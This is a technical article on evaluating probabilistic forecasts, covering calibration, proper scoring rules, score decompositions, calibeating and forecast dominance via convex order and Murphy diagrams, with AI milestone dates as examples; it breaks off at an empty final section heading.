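# Choosing among calibrated forecasts by expected score, with intervals and sets for AI milestones

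## Forecasts, calibration and scores

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened, either to judge the forecasters or to choose among them. Suppose two people give probabilities for the same 1,000 yes-or-no events, of which 500 happen. The first says 50% every time. The second says 90% for 500 of the events, of which 450 happen, and 10% for the other 500, of which 50 happen. Both are calibrated, meaning that the share of events that happened matches each probability they gave. Calibration alone therefore doesn't settle which of them to consult about the next event.

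Both forecasters agree with the record, so agreement cannot explain why the second looks like the obvious choice. Explaining that, and saying how large the second forecaster's advantage is, requires a measure of quality that goes beyond agreement.

### Calibration

The two forecasters are both calibrated, which means that among cases given the same forecast, the outcome occurs as often as predicted. Dawid's example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) is that, in the long run, rain should fall on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. To check this, one groups days with similar forecasts and plots the proportion that were wet against the forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

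Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. A single wet day after a forecast of 30% is almost no evidence about calibration, since a calibrated forecaster expects rain on three in ten such days. Checking calibration means comparing forecasts with observed frequencies, which does not require a "true" probability of rain for any particular day. Dawid doubted that anyone could determine such a probability, because forecasters might not agree on which days count as alike.

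Real forecasters can be badly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau by the probability stated. It rained only half the time after forecasts of 80% or more, and 7% of the time after forecasts below 20%. Rain was still more frequent after higher forecasts, so the forecasts were informative despite being poorly calibrated. A user who knows the forecaster's record can correct for this. If events given a 30% probability have happened 20% of the time, the user can read "30%" as "20%". Dawid reports that this correction is commonly suggested.

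Such relabelling doesn't help the forecaster who always says 50%, because that forecaster's scale is already correct and the forecasts don't distinguish one event from another. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who is calibrated only because they give the long-run frequency of rain every day. Brier also wrote that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster uses each probability. Forecasts near 0% and 100% are generally the most useful, provided that the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

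### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most familiar rules for yes-or-no events are these:

Brier score: (p − y)²

Logarithmic score: −log p if the event happens, −log(1 − p) if it does not

The Brier score and the logarithmic score differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. Lower is better under both. If a forecaster says 99% and is wrong, the Brier score is 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, and the logarithmic score is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes, but the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. At 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*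 (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

A single penalty is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so evaluators average over many events. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) gives the usual procedure, which is to compute each competitor's mean score over the same test cases and prefer the smallest. The cases must be the same because some are easier than others. In a desert town, for example, anyone can get a very low average penalty by forecasting "almost no chance of rain" every morning.

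The expected score is a forecaster's average penalty in the long run. For a single event, it is the sum of the penalties for each outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance and the forecaster says 60%, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22.

### Why the rule must be proper

The Brier score was developed for weather forecasts, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade them. Brier observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their grade than to analyse the weather, so they may announce something other than what they think will happen. He wanted a scoring rule that gave them no reason to do this.

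Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Some Weather Bureau staff criticised the method at first. Brier attributed most of the criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

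A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition.

That the Brier score is strictly proper takes three lines to prove. Suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. Then:

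expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared term (p − q)² is zero when the report p equals the belief q, and any other report raises the expected penalty. The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and the decomposition that separates calibration from the rest of the score starts from it. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is also lowest when p equals q, since it falls as p rises towards q and increases once p passes q.

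Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas reward false certainty. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, rather than its square. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Reporting 100% would lower the expected penalty to 0.30, so forecasters in a contest using this rule would tend to report 0% or 100%.

A milder failure is a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster gets a penalty of 1 when the outcome he called less likely happens, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes 70% then does equally well by reporting 51%, 70% or 99%. The rule is proper because no report has a lower expected penalty than his true belief, but it gives him no reason to prefer that report to any other above 50%.

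*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows with real weather data how an improper score can favour overconfident forecasts. The data were 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with forecasts made 48 hours ahead by five runs of a weather model. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of five forecasts into a bell curve centred on their average, with a width equal to their spread times some factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best average score. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread suggested, so the curves needed widening. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper rules, but 0.05 under the linear score, an improper rule that rewards the height of the curve at the observed value. Tuning by the linear score would have made forecasts that were already overconfident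 nearly certain.

Many scoring rules are strictly proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

### Five forms of forecast

So far every forecast has been a single probability. Forecasts of technology also come in other forms, and which scores apply depends on the form. The table uses invented figures to show five forms of forecast for one milestone, the first AI system to complete, without help, a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month.

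| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability by a date | "30% by the end of 2028" |
| Distribution over dates | "10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031, 90% by the end of 2040", with a figure for every other date too |
| Interval with a stated coverage | "Between the start of 2028 and the end of 2040, with 80% probability" |
| Outcome set with a gap | "By the end of 2028 or after the end of 2035, with 80% probability" |
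| Probability set | "Between 10% and 50% by the end of 2028" |

A forecast that gives the probability of a milestone by a date, such as the end of 2028, has a yes-or-no outcome, so it can be scored with the Brier or logarithmic formula as soon as the date has passed. The score is the same whether the milestone arrives in January 2029 or never.

A distribution gives a probability for the yes-or-no question at every date. It can also include the possibility that no such system ever appears. In the example, the last 10% covers that possibility as well as all dates after 2040. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) calls the concentration of a distribution its sharpness. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can judge it on the day they are made, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. A distribution with nearly all its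 probability in 2029 is sharper than one spread over three decades, even if the milestone then arrives in 2045.

The interval in the table is the central 80% interval of the same distribution. It leaves out the 10% of probability before 2028 and the 10% after 2040. An interval like this is easier to state than the full distribution but gives less information, since a reader cannot tell from it whether the forecaster thinks 2029 or 2039 is more likely.

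For intervals and sets, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Dawid gives the example of a forecast with a 75% probability that the day's highest temperature in Denver will be between 63 and 67 degrees Fahrenheit. A forecaster who issues such intervals daily is calibrated if 75% of them contain the actual high. Correct coverage alone is weak evidence that a forecaster is good, as calibration was for the forecaster who always said 50%. Somebody could reach roughly 80% coverage by giving an interval of the next thousand years for eight AI milestones in ten and a single day next week for the other two. The interval score therefore penalizes width as well as misses.

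An outcome set is any set of values said to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and an interval is the simplest case. A set with a gap is useful when a forecaster thinks a milestone will come either early or late, but probably not in between. For example, the forecaster might expect present methods either to reach the milestone within a couple of years or to stall, leaving the field in need of a new idea that takes a decade to find. A single interval covering both possibilities would have to include 2029 to 2035, which the forecaster thinks unlikely. Coverage works as it does for intervals, because the date is either in the set or outside it. The forecaster has to say in advance whether "after the end of 2035" includes "never".

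A probability set, which statisticians also call an imprecise forecast, gives a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. A forecaster may use a set when the evidence rules out very low and very high probabilities but gives no good reason to prefer 20% to 40%.

The interval is a range of dates, while the probability set is a range of probabilities. They are easy to confuse because both are written as "between" two numbers. The milestone arrives on some date, which falls inside or outside the interval, and the 80% is how often outcomes should fall inside. The probability set has no coverage in this sense, because when 2028 ends the milestone has either happened or not, and neither result is a number that could lie between 10% and 50%. The example also gives no probability that the range is correct, and doesn't define what being correct would mean for a single event.

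Replacing the range with its midpoint would change the forecast again. Suppose a company will pay for a precaution if the chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 is above 20%. It would pay if the forecast were 30%, but if the forecast were "between 10% and 50%", it would first have to choose which number in the range to act on.

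## Proof that calibration leaves the score open

A forecaster's average penalty is the sum of two parts. The first grows with the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second depends on how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same forecast. Calibration does not determine the second part, so two calibrated forecasters can have very different scores.

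### The Brier score in two parts

To separate the parts, sort the events by forecast, so that all those with a forecast of 90% form one group, all those with 80% another, and so on. Take a group with forecast p, and let f be the share of its events that happened. Each of those events cost the forecaster (1 − p)², and each of the others cost p², so the group's average penalty is:

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

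The algebra is the same as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, with the frequency f in place of the belief q. Averaging over the groups, and weighting each by its number of events, gives:

Brier score = average of (p − f)² + average of f(1 − f)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement score, which is the variance of the outcomes within the groups. A group adds nothing to the refinement score if all or none of its events happened, and it adds the most, 0.25, if half of them did. Lower is better for both terms.

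Both forecasters in the opening example have a calibration error of zero, so their Brier scores equal their refinement scores. The one who always says 50% puts all 1,000 events in a single group, and half of them happened, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other has one group with a frequency of 90% and one with a frequency of 10%. The score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in each group, and therefore 0.09 overall.

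Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two separate tasks: sorting the days into groups and choosing a probability to label each group. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. The sorting is perfect, so the refinement score is 0. The labels are wrong by 25 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.0625, which is also the total score. A forecaster who says 50% every day has correct labels but a total score of 0.25, four times as high, because the days are not sorted.

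The split needs forecasts that recur. If no two forecasts are equal, every group contains one event, f is always 0 or 1, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, avoid this by limiting the forecaster to a fixed list of probabilities, and note that many weather forecasters use only one decimal place. An evaluator can also group similar forecasts, but then the two terms no longer add up exactly to the score.

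### Uncertainty and discrimination

The refinement score depends partly on the forecaster and partly on the events. To separate these, let b be the share of all the events that happened. The variance of all the outcomes, b(1 − b), equals the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, so the Brier score is also:

b(1 − b) − average of (f − b)² + average of (p − f)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the events, which is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall frequency b every time. It is the same for everyone who forecasts those events. The second term, the discrimination (also called resolution), measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the overall frequency, and it lowers the score. The third term is the calibration error again. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this three-part form in 1973.

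In the opening example the uncertainty is 0.25. The 50% forecaster has zero discrimination, so its score is 0.25. The frequency in each of the other forecaster's groups differs from the overall frequency by 0.4, which gives a discrimination of 0.4² = 0.16 and a score of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

In the formula, discrimination can be anything from zero, when all the groups have the same frequency, to b(1 − b), when each group contains only events that happened or only events that did not. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and b(1 − b). That upper limit is 0.25 if half the events happen, but only 0.0196 if 2% happen. When events are that rare, even the best and worst of these calibrated forecasters have scores that look close together.

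### The same split for every proper rule

The argument does not require squared errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the three-part form for every strictly proper rule and any finite list of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine. He credits Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg with a similar 1982 result for yes-or-no events.

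Write s(p, q) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports p when the chance is q. The derivation uses two quantities:

Entropy: e(q) = s(q, q)

Divergence: d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q)

The entropy is the penalty that remains when the report is exactly right. The divergence is the extra penalty for reporting p instead, and a rule is proper when this is never negative. By these definitions, the average penalty in a group with forecast p and frequency f is d(p, f) + e(f). Averaging over the groups gives:

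expected score = average of d(p, f) + average of e(f)

To get the three-part form, consider someone who reports b for every event. In a group with frequency f, this person's average penalty is s(b, f), or e(f) + d(b, f). Over all the groups it comes to e(b), because the events as a whole happen with frequency b. The average of e(f) is therefore e(b) minus the average of d(b, f), and so:

expected score = e(b) − average of d(b, f) + average of d(p, f)

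For the Brier score, e(q) is q(1 − q) and d(p, q) is (p − q)², which recovers the earlier formulas. For the logarithmic score, e(q) is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), the entropy of information theory. Under the logarithmic score, the 50% forecaster scores 0.693 and the 90/10 forecaster scores 0.325.

Foster and Hart (2025) prove the two-part version in *Proper Calibeating* for any finite record of forecasts and outcomes, without assuming the outcomes follow a probability law. The split therefore holds even if nobody can say what the "true" chance of an event was.

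*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) uses the split to show that relabelling a forecaster's groups changes only the first term. This assumes that the terms are computed with the original groups. The best relabelling replaces each p with f, and the score that remains is the average entropy of the frequencies. If the 90/10 forecaster starts saying 50% for everything, the new forecasts are calibrated, but the score rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The added 0.16 is an error in the labels if we use the original two groups, and a loss of discrimination if we use the single new group.

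Evaluators sometimes measure calibration and discrimination with separate statistics instead of taking both from one score. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) examines two such statistics that are popular in insurance, where the forecast is an average such as the expected cost of a claim. One is the Gini score, a common measure of discrimination. Both statistics weight errors by amounts that depend on the forecasts under evaluation, so the standard differs between forecasters. Delong and Wüthrich recommend using the terms of Murphy's split instead.

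### Reading the expected score off the forecasts

For a calibrated forecaster, f equals p in every group, so the calibration error is zero and the expected score is the average of e(p), the entropy of each forecast. This average doesn't depend on the outcomes, so anyone can compute it on the day the forecasts are made.

Suppose that a calibrated forecaster gives 5% for 40 events, 20% for 30 and 60% for another 30. The expected Brier score is:

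0.4 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.139

Another calibrated forecast with an expected Brier score of 0.12 on the same events is the better choice under that score, but a different proper scoring rule may rank the two forecasts differently. The sharpness principle, which recommends the more concentrated of two calibrated forecasts, rests on the same idea.

The formula fails if the evaluator assumes that the forecaster is calibrated without checking. Anyone can get a low average entropy by stating probabilities near 0% or 100%, and always stating 0% or 100% gives an average entropy of zero. Ranking forecasters by average entropy without checking their calibration would therefore reward false certainty.

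Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing the two numbers once the outcomes are known: the score that forecasters should expect if their own probabilities are right, and the score they actually get. If an event's chance is q, a forecaster who says p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). On average, the actual score minus this one is:

(p − q)(2p − 1)

A forecaster's average actual score minus the score they expect is positive when the forecast is overconfident. Someone who says 95% when the chance is 90% expects a score of 0.0475 but averages 0.0925. The difference is negative when the forecast lies between 50% and the true chance. In the article's simulations of 1,000 events each, systematic over- and underconfidence changed the self-computed score much more than the actual one. A forecaster's own estimate of their score is therefore least reliable when they are miscalibrated,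 which is when a user most needs to check it.

The difference is also zero whenever p is 50%, whatever the chance of the event. A forecaster can therefore get a perfect result by answering 50% to every question, so the article warns that the measure is not proper.

### Calibration without knowledge of the subject

Always saying 50% gives calibrated forecasts only if half the events happen. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a more elaborate method works for any sequence of events. By choosing forecasts partly at random, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can make the stated probabilities match the frequencies as closely as desired in the long run.

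A forecaster who doesn't randomize has no such guarantee. An opponent who controls the weather and can work out each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. All the low forecasts would then precede rain and all the high ones dry days, so the calibration error would be at least 0.25, whatever method the forecaster used.

Foster and Vohra's short 2011 proof treats forecasting as a game of fixed length against this opponent. The forecaster may announce 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and loses an amount equal to the calibration error. Suppose first that the opponent must reveal a strategy, possibly randomized, for choosing the weather. The forecaster can then calculate each day's probability of rain and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. In a long game, the frequencies come out close to the forecasts, and the expected calibration error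 is at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, because the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy revealed in advance, there is also a single randomized way of forecasting that does as well against all of them without seeing the opponent's strategy.

A calibrated record therefore does not prove expertise, and stricter checks help less than one might expect. Suppose that two dry days always precede two wet days, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, over odd days and over even days, even though two dry days in a row guarantee rain on the next. One could add checks for that pattern and many others. But Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that a forecaster who does not know the true probabilities can, with high probability, pass any test that gives a result after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes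 someone who does know them.

A proper score is harder to exploit this way, because an uninformed forecaster cannot in general lower the refinement score. For a fair coin, the refinement score stays near 0.25 under any method. Where the weather has a pattern, only forecasts that follow the pattern will lower it. Even so, Foster and Vohra regard proper scores as good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one. A Brier score of 0.20 may be the best anyone could achieve on some questions and very poor on others, and the evaluator would have to know the entropy of the events to tell which.

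### Calibeating

If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowledge, an expert should be able to become calibrated without giving up any knowledge. With hindsight, the expert can easily do this by replacing each forecast with the event's frequency in its group. The groups stay the same, so the refinement score does too, and the Brier score falls by exactly the old forecasts' calibration error. Foster and Hart call beating the old forecasts by this amount "calibeating".

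But the frequencies are unknown at the time of forecasting, and a forecaster's habits can change. Foster and Hart proved that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on previous days with the same forecast achieves the same improvement in the long run. Their result does not assume that the weather or the forecaster is stable.

The rule quickly corrects the forecaster who says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. Suppose it replaces each forecast with 50% the first time that forecast appears, when there is no record to use. Each of those two replacements has a penalty of 0.25. From then on, the rule turns every "75%" into 100% and every "25%" into 0%, without error. After 100 days the average penalty is 0.5/100, or 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the original forecasts.

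The replacement forecasts need not be calibrated. A second, randomized procedure produces calibrated forecasts whose refinement score is no worse than that of the original forecasts. Both results extend to several forecasters at once, and Hart adds on his web page that the combined forecast does at least as well in the long run as the best fixed weighted average of the individual forecasts.

Not all of these results carry over to other scores. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that when the calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it also goes to zero under every bounded proper score. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so this result doesn't cover it. An improvement in refinement under the Brier score may not be an improvement under another proper score, and Foster and Hart construct two calibrated forecasters whose ranking reverses when the score changes. The simple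 replacement rule still works for every proper score whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast.

### Whether to require calibration first

Some evaluators check calibration first and compare only the forecasters who pass. To test this policy, suppose that half the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance. A forecaster can tell which are which, but gives them chances of 95% and 5%. The table compares this forecaster with others.

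| Forecasts | Calibration error | Refinement score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% always | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.0925 | 0.346 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | infinite |

The 95/5 forecaster fails a strict calibration test that the 50% forecaster passes, but has a Brier score less than half as high and a logarithmic score about half as high (lower is better for both). Even complete certainty would raise the informed forecaster's Brier score by only 0.01 over calibrated probabilities. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily, and under it the informed forecaster scores worse than the 50% forecaster once the stated probabilities go slightly beyond 99.9% and 0.1%.

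Calibration error matters more when the forecaster has little discrimination to offset it. Suppose each event has either a 55% or a 45% chance, and a forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart says 70% and 30%. The refinement score is 0.2475 and the calibration error is 0.0225, for a total of 0.27. This forecaster knows more than someone who always says 50%, but does worse, since always saying 50% scores 0.25. Bröcker concludes that no general ranking of uncalibrated forecasts is possible, even when one forecaster has all the information the other has.

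A better reason for insisting on calibration is that many users take a forecast at face value. Suppose a flood would do damage of 100 and a precaution that prevents all of it costs 8. A user who hears "50%" every time always pays, and loses 8 per case. A user who hears either "95%" or "5%" pays only after hearing "95%". When the forecast is "5%", the real chance is 10%, so the expected loss is 10. The average loss is 9, so this user would do better with the uninformative 50% forecasts. The same is true for any cost between 5 and 10 or between 90 and 95. The 95/5 forecasts are better for costs between 10 and 90, and the two are equally good for all other costs.

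Foster and Hart give a general version of this argument. Each decision problem of this kind defines a proper score whose penalty is the user's loss. Under that score, the calibration error equals the user's regret, the loss they could have avoided by choosing, with hindsight, the best single action for each forecast value. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no such regret, whatever the costs are. But having no regret doesn't guarantee small losses. When the precaution costs 30, the user of the 50% forecasts has no regret but loses 30 per case, while the user of the 95/5 forecasts loses 20.

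Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, rejected calibration as a standard for judging forecasters, partly because a calibration curve can mislead when the questions are connected. If a forecaster gives each of ten neighbouring towns a 30% chance of rain, one storm can make all ten forecasts look too low. It would be a mistake to adjust the forecaster's future forecasts because of that one storm.

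His second objection draws on the main theorem of Dawid's paper. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to be calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters can disagree about everything and both be sure of being calibrated, so the requirement of calibration gives neither a reason to prefer the other's opinions. But the theorem describes what forecasters expect of themselves, and a real record can still show that one of them was wrong.

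Seidenfeld also argued that, over a short run, a calibration score gives forecasters an incentive to hide what they know. Suppose there are ten independent events, five with a 90% chance and five with a 10% chance, and the only penalty is the calibration error. Honest forecasts form two groups of five, and chance variation in each group's frequency gives an expected penalty of 0.09/5 = 0.018. Someone who says 50% ten times has one group of ten and an expected penalty of 0.009, half as much. A strict calibration test creates a similar incentive, but a strictly proper score removes it by also penalizing the lost discrimination.

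Relabelling can repair miscalibration but not a lack of discrimination, which is a reason to be lenient about calibration. With a short record, however, the user may not be able to tell whether the forecasts need relabelling. Out of 20 events forecast at 95%, we expect 19 to happen if the forecast is right and 18 if the true probability is 90%, and a difference of one event could easily be due to luck.

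Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, distinguishes finding out who has forecast better in the past from deciding who will forecast better in future. He considers scoring rules suitable for the first task, and calibration unsuitable for comparing forecasters in the present because it is a long-run property. A separate calibration requirement adds little when judging past forecasts, because a proper score already includes calibration error with the appropriate weight. The requirement matters more when the outcomes are still unknown, because the entropy formula is valid only for calibrated forecasters, and the evidence that they are calibrated has to come from their record on other questions.

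## When every proper score prefers the same calibrated forecast

A calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average entropy of the forecasts, and each proper scoring rule has its own entropy. Two rules can therefore rank the same two calibrated forecasters differently. For some pairs, however, one forecaster's expected score is at least as good as the other's under every proper rule. That forecaster dominates the other, and a user who must rely on one of them can choose it without first choosing a rule.

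### Garbling

Suppose that an assistant hears the 90% and 10% forecasts from the opening example and passes them on badly. On hearing "90%", the assistant reports "70%" with probability 3/4 and "30%" with probability 1/4. On hearing "10%", the assistant reports "30%" with probability 3/4 and "70%" with probability 1/4. The two original groups are equally large, so three-quarters of the events reported at "70%" come from the 90% group and the rest from the 10% group. The share of them that happen is:

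0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

By the same reasoning, 30% of the events reported at "30%" happen. The assistant's forecasts are calibrated, but their Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the originals.

Replacing forecasts at random, without looking at the outcomes, is called garbling. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg used it in 1983 to compare calibrated forecasters of yes-or-no events. In their terms, the 90/10 forecaster is "at least as refined" as a calibrated 70/30 forecaster, because garbling the 90/10 forecasts can produce forecasts as informative as the 70/30 ones. The idea comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who called one experiment sufficient for another if adding noise to the first experiment's results could reproduce the second's.

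Anyone with the 90/10 forecasts can garble them into "70%" and "30%" forecasts, act as a user of those forecasts would, and have the same average losses. The 90/10 forecasts are therefore at least as good for every decision, and usually better, since the user doesn't have to garble them.

The comparison depends on how often each forecaster uses each probability and how often the events then happen, so it holds even if nobody garbled anything. The 70/30 forecaster may never have met the 90/10 forecaster and may rely on entirely different evidence.

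### Convex order

*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) extends this comparison from probabilities to forecasts of any average, such as expected inflation. A probability is the average of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. A forecast of an average is calibrated if, among the cases where the forecast is x, the outcomes average x.

By their theorem, one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when it is larger in convex order. That is, every convex function, one whose graph is straight or curves upwards, has at least as large an average value over the dominating forecasts. Squaring is convex, and two calibrated forecasts of the same outcomes have the same average, so the dominating forecast must have at least as large a variance. A larger variance is enough for dominance if both sets of calibrated forecasts follow bell curves, but not in general.

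Convex order and garbling are two descriptions of the same relation. Volker Strassen proved in 1965 that one set of forecasts is larger (more variable) in convex order than another exactly when we can pair the two sets so that the forecasts paired with each value x in the smaller set average x. In the assistant's case, three-quarters of the "70%" reports were originally 90% and a quarter were originally 10%, and these average 70%.

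Economists use the same relation to compare investments, but the preference is reversed. If two investments have the same average return and one is larger in convex order, every risk-averse investor prefers the other. Economists describe the riskier investment as the safer one "plus noise". Krüger and Ziegel avoid the word "noise" for calibrated forecasts, because the extra variation in these forecasts reflects extra information.

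The clearest source of dominance is having more information. Krüger and Ziegel report a 2014 result by Hajo Holzmann and Matthias Eulert that if two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one has all the other's information and possibly more, the better-informed one dominates. Suppose the less informed forecaster gives each event in a group a 30% chance. The better-informed one might divide the group into events with a 10% chance and events with a 50% chance, but if both forecasters are calibrated, those chances must average 30% across the group. Likewise, an ideal forecast made the day before an event dominates one made a week before, because everything known a week ahead is still known a day ahead.

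One forecaster can also dominate another without having the other's information. In an example from Krüger and Ziegel, the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution and an average of zero. One forecaster sees only the first two quantities and forecasts their sum. Another sees only the third and forecasts its value. Both are calibrated, and the forecaster who sees two quantities dominates.

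### One score for each decision threshold

For yes-or-no events, checking a single family of very simple rules is enough to cover every proper scoring rule, which would be impossible to do one by one. Suppose a user can pay t to prevent a loss of 1. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of the event is above t, so t is the user's decision threshold. In the earlier flood example, the threshold was 8% because a precaution costing 8 prevented damage of 100.

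Now compare this user with someone who knows the outcome in advance. A user who pays when nothing happens has wasted t. A user who doesn't pay and suffers the loss of 1 could have avoided it for t, so the mistake costs 1 − t. The elementary score at threshold t is the cost of these mistakes:

t, if p > t and the event does not happen

1 − t, if p ≤ t and the event happens

0 otherwise

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of elementary scores, apart from some technical exceptions. This was already known for yes-or-no events, and they proved similar results for forecasts of averages and quantiles. When the weights vary smoothly, with w(t) as the weight at threshold t, the formula is:

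score = ∫ w(t) × (elementary score at t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

For the Brier score, the weight is 2 at every threshold. If the event doesn't happen, the elementary score is t at thresholds below p and zero above p, so the total is the integral of 2t from 0 to p, which is p². If the event happens, the total is the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)². For the logarithmic score, the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), and the same steps give −log(1 − p) if the event doesn't happen and −log p if it does.

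The spherical score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is 1 − q/√(p² + (1 − p)²), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. The table compares the weights of the three rules. The weights at 90% and 99% are the same as those at 10% and 1%, respectively.

| Scoring rule | Weight at 1% | Weight at 10% | Weight at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 101 | 11.1 | 4 |
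| Spherical | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 |

Only the relative weights within a row matter for ranking forecasters. The logarithmic score gives thresholds near 0% and 100% far more weight than those in the middle, so it penalizes false certainty heavily. The spherical score gives more weight to the middle thresholds. Putting all the weight at 50% gives the earlier rule that was proper but not strictly proper, because a user with that threshold cares only about which side of 50% the forecast is on.

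None of the weights can be negative. So if one forecaster's average elementary score is at least as good as another's at every threshold, it is at least as good under every mix, and the first forecaster dominates the second.

For calibrated forecasters, this leads directly to convex order. Take a group of events with forecast p, where a share p of the events happen. At threshold t, the group's average elementary score is t(1 − p) if p is above t, and (1 − t)p if it is not. A single expression covers both cases:

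(1 − t)p − max(p − t, 0)

Over all the groups, p averages to b, the share of all events that happened. The forecaster's average elementary score is therefore:

(1 − t)b − average of max(p − t, 0)

The first term is the same for everyone who forecasts those events, so a calibrated forecaster does better at threshold t if their average of max(p − t, 0) is higher. The function max(p − t, 0) is zero until p reaches t and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex in p. A calibrated forecast that is larger in convex order is therefore at least as good at every threshold.

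The converse holds because any convex function is roughly a straight line plus a weighted mix of these bent lines. The straight line has the same average for both forecasters, since both sets of forecasts average b. So if one forecaster is at least as good at every threshold, the average of every convex function is at least as large for that forecaster. Krüger and Ziegel's proof uses the same argument for averages of any quantity.

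### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the decision threshold. Lower scores are better, and one forecaster dominates another if the first forecaster's curve is never above the second's. The area under the curve is half the Brier score. Meteorologists have drawn such diagrams since the 1950s, and Ehm and colleagues named them after Allan Murphy, who studied them in 1977.

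For a finite record, it is enough to compare the two curves at each probability that either forecaster has stated and just below it, because the difference between the curves is a straight line between neighbouring stated probabilities.

Ehm and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial data on ten forecasters and 21 events. One forecaster dominates the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One forecaster has the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but four others are each the sole best at some other threshold. With only 21 events, luck could easily explain some of these differences, and a forecaster who dominates in a record may not dominate in the long run.

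### Ten events, two calibrated forecasters

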